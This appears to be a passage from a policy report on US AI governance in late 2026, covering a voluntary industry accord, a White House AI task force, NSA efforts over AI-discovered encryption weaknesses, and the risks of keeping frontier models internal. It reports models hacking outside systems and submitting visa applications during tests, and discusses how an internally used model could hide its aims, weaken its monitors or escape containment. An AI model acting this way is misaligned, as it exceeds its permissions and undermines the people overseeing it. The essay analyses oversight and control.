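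The arguments for keeping the questions secret don't apply to the procedure. Attackers gain nothing from knowing how a developer can appeal a decision or how officials choose trusted partners. Some in Washington defended the loose arrangement as flexible enough for a fast-moving technology, but officials can revise published rules too.

The choice of partners carries the greatest risk of favouritism. Early use of a leading model helps a company repair its software before its competitors can, and may help it build better products. An official could reward a political ally with a place on the list, or delay a critic's model by a few weeks at a crucial time. No public evidence shows that officials chose OpenAI's 20 customers this way, but the customers' names were secret, so nobody could check. Publishing the names once a model is on general sale would expose most abuses of this kind and reveal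 nothing about the tests. If some partners had to stay secret, the government could still publish their number and give Congress the names.

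## September to December 2026: intelligence agencies and unreleased models

In the summer, officials and developers argued mostly about who could use models that were about to go on sale. By autumn, the more worrying models were ones that developers had not offered to anyone. Some had hacked other organisations during tests, and researchers testing other models had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. The White House responded with a voluntary accord and a task force led by the head of the intelligence agencies, while the NSA privately pressed developers to stop part of their research.

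### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which host models on classified networks, were not among the six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

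- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

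The first layer starts during training, so it covers models that never go on sale. The June framework for early government access left out developers' own experiments. This gap was more obvious by September, because Anthropic had by then reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta had joined OpenAI in disclosing a similar incident.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

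On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people doing roughly what the accord's first two layers require, and they made too little difference. The outside auditor and the board committee could help in such a case, because executives would find it harder to ignore them. However, the auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or the public what the auditor found.

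The accord also covers only the companies, not agencies that run a model on their own classified networks. The developer's auditor could not examine that use without a security clearance and the agency's consent.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks are also members, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

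*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority. It can coordinate and recommend, but only an agency with its own legal powers can issue a binding order.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

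Michael's task is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned all AI companies that the Force would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". The warning was threatening even without new powers, because the Commerce Department had used export law in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

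Michael is an odd choice to receive these reports. He had led the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic, which was still in court, so a frank report about a misbehaving model could become evidence against the company. For a similar reason, NASA collects American pilots' confidential reports of their own mistakes. Pilots would be less candid with the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. Developers would probably report more if Michael's system sent their reports to a body that neither bought their models nor decided on sanctions.

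A practical argument for giving Clayton the job is that he oversees the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. But the job also covers much that has little to do with spying. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that Clayton now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

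Representative Lori Trahan had objected to this kind of arrangement in August, when the White House refused to publish its framework for testing models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes her as saying that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a civilian-led system. The NSA could still run the secret tests under her proposal.

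Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He has experience of self-regulation from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business because Congress gave its rules legal force. An AI body without similar backing could only ask developers to comply.

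### How the weaknesses in encryption became public

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets by making them unreadable without a key. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. It was always possible that a mathematician would find a faster way to solve one of them, and in 2026 AI models made such a discovery more likely.

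According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. These private talks had begun in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

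It is uncertain how far the companies complied. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said all three had. One said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google had practically stopped in November. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency.

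The public learned of the findings on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, said American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate notice from the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if an attack needs so much computing power that few could attempt it soon. The flaws could still threaten secrets that have to stay safe for decades.

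The NSA urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the new federal post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies planned to move their own critical systems first and finish the rest in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

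The companies had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement does not name any affected algorithm or mention a pause.

Bitcoin relies on cryptography, and its value fell sharply after the December announcement, which was too vague for investors to tell how badly bitcoin was affected. System owners, however, could act on the warning without knowing the details, because the remedy was to adopt the new standards in any case. Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves to those standards.

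### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in Fortune on 4 December for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her position leaves room for withholding an attack method while people upgrade, so she and the NSA differ mainly on whether researchers should stop looking for such methods.

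There is a good case for withholding the methods. A software company can often repair a flaw with a single update, but replacing encryption means changing browsers, bank systems, identity cards and machines that nobody has updated in years. A published method could not be withdrawn, and it would help attackers until those changes were finished.

Pausing the research protects against theft in a way that withholding the results cannot, because nobody can steal a discovery that has not been made. If the companies' security is weak, further research might give China attacks that it would not otherwise have found for some time. The NSA may also know from its own spying how close China is to finding them, which outsiders cannot judge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the government's authority on this question. He told a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because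 the government had such a strong interest in it.

However, American companies do not control the pace of foreign research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applies to cryptography, Chinese researchers could by January match a result that Anthropic reached in October. Anthropic and OpenAI may not finish upgrading their own systems until June, and many organisations will take longer. Secrecy could therefore protect the public for at most part of the transition.

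A pause on attacking old encryption could also slow the testing of its replacement. Cryptographers trust a system after many skilled people have tried and failed to break it, and the new standards need this scrutiny at least as much as the old ones. The companies made a similar argument in their joint statement, citing Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They disagreed with part of the NSA's approach but cooperated with the rest.

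The public evidence supports withholding the methods much more strongly than it supports a long pause. A short pause could still be sensible if the companies used it to tighten security, as they did for their most capable models, according to the joint statement.

By early December, the NSA was considering more lasting restrictions. Reuters' sources said the agency had shown the companies proposed rules that would require American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users could do, and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

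The clearance rule would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and largely failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. Many of the companies' experts are foreign. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified. Some of those researchers could move to countries without such rules, and the United States would then lose their skills and no longer know what they were finding.

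A first look would extend the NSA's conflict of interest to cryptography, since it could use a weakness for years before warning anyone, as it did with the flaw behind EternalBlue. In this case it warned the public within months. But it had little choice about warning people eventually, because at least two companies had found weaknesses and were changing their own systems.

### The DES cipher

The NSA and IBM have kept an attack on encryption secret before, and the outcome was fairly good for the public. In the early 1970s, the US government asked for a standard cipher for sensitive but unclassified data. IBM designed the one that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the NSA reviewed it.

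IBM's researchers discovered a powerful general attack on ciphers, which the NSA appears to have known already, and designed DES to resist it. At the NSA's request, they did not explain their design choices, because doing so would have revealed the attack. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this in 1994 and wrote that disclosure would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

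The secrecy made outside experts suspicious. They could see that parts of the cipher followed some hidden plan, and some thought the NSA had planted a backdoor. Then two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, found the attack independently and published it in 1990. They discovered that DES resisted it unusually well. The secret had lasted about 16 years, during which DES had protected its users from an attack they didn't know about.

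Users of other ciphers were less fortunate. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and researchers soon broke it with this kind of attack. NTT's designers might have avoided this weakness if the Americans had published what they knew.

The NSA also weakened DES by pressing IBM to shorten the key. The final version had 56 bits instead of the 64 in IBM's proposal. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so someone trying every key had 256 times fewer to test. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. The NSA had protected Americans from an attack that others might discover, but had left them exposed to a search of every key, which at first only organisations with enormous computers, such as the NSA, could have carried out.

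The DES case supports keeping a method secret if everyone gets the protection. IBM could build its defence into the cipher before anyone used it, so nobody needed a warning. In 2026 the weak encryption was already in use around the world, and the government had to announce a problem before people would spend money on replacing it. Foreign researchers also learned from that announcement that there was something to find.

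A secret like this is also harder to keep now than in the 1970s, when very few people outside intelligence agencies studied ciphers. In 2026, two companies reported separate findings within months of each other, and other developers are training models with similar skills. Secrecy is unlikely to last even two years, let alone 16.

### Models the administration rejected

The cryptography dispute also revealed more about the NSA's influence over new models. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays their release. He writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the system to "a secret regulatory regime".

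VandeHei names neither the models nor his sources. The "several" models he mentions might include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. If so, his report would add little, because those cases are already public. If he means other models, officials have been secretly blocking releases, despite the White House's assurance in July that companies make these decisions themselves.

VandeHei calls the handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". The officials may also have been right to reject some models, but nobody can check that without knowing which models they rejected and what the tests found.

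A developer whose model is rejected for release still has the weights and can use the model to write software or train the next one. If the NSA tested the model, it may have access too. Rejecting a release can therefore restrict a model meant for everyone to its developer and the state, even if nobody intended this.

### Keeping a model inside the company

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

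Outsiders cannot tell how widespread these doubts are, because the employees were unnamed and "many" could mean dozens or thousands. But employees can see test results that nobody else can, and a company hoping to sell a model gains little when its staff call it unsafe. Their doubts are also consistent with the incidents the companies had disclosed.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

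*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, explains why internal use carries risks of its own. A developer's staff often use a new model months before customers do, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and they have reason to give it more access than any customer would. A model that helps with AI research may read the company's code, run experiments on its computers and help train the next model. If such a model had aims its developers did not intend, it would have far more opportunities than a public chatbot to hide them, weaken the tools that monitor it, or pass them on to its successor.

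Stix and colleagues also worry that if models do more of the research that produces better models, a company could gain capabilities quickly without hiring anyone or launching a product. Outsiders would see few signs of it. A small group could then have a much stronger model than anyone else, which is one of the conditions that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought could make a coup possible.

A model on sale gets more outside scrutiny than one used only internally. Researchers and customers find faults that the developer missed, as Amazon did with Fable 5, and courts and journalists can examine the harm it does. Stix and colleagues therefore want developers to apply safety tests and access limits to internal use as well, let an oversight body control that use, and share some information with the government. American laboratories must already register to hold certain dangerous germs, even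 if they never sell them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little it may help to exclude customers. Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model around the clock, and that each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance every hour of starting an incident that nobody can stop. The copies run for 87.6 million hours a year between them, so the chance of at least one such incident in a year is

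1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^87,600,000 ≈ 8.4%.

Keeping the model from the public prevents the additional incidents that public copies would have caused, but it does not change this figure. If an intelligence agency then ran 1,000 more copies in similar conditions, the total would rise to about 9.2%. If the agency connected its copies to more dangerous systems, so that each was ten times as likely to cause such an incident, the total would be about 16%. In this example, the risk depends more on what the copies can do than on how many customers the developer has.

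The effect of state-only access depends on the alternative. Compared with a public release, it would keep criminals from using the model. But if the developer would otherwise keep the model to itself, giving it to an agency adds users and cannot reduce outside misuse any further.

An agency could still make an internal model safer in other ways. The NSA could help protect the weights from foreign spies, and its testers could try to break the company's containment with methods the company does not know about. Officials also own no shares in the company, so they might be more willing than its executives to stop a training run. The agency could provide most of these benefits by inspecting the model on the developer's premises, without using the model in its own operations. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested unreleased models without using them in spy operations.

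Operational use brings new dangers. The NSA would probably want a model like this for breaking into foreign networks, and the same skills would help the model escape from a closed system. On a classified network, only the agency would see the warning signs, and its officials would have a reason to play them down if they came to depend on the model.

Government contracts could even keep a dangerous project going. A developer that cannot sell its best model to the public has less money to train a stronger one, and may have to solve the safety problem first. If the government paid for access, the developer could continue without persuading anyone else that the model was safe. None of the demands made by employees who want training to stop would be met.

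Michael's incident reporting system is for AI companies, so it may not cover a model that misbehaves inside an agency. Clayton oversees both the NSA and the task force, and would have to decide whether to tell anyone about a failure in an agency he is responsible for.
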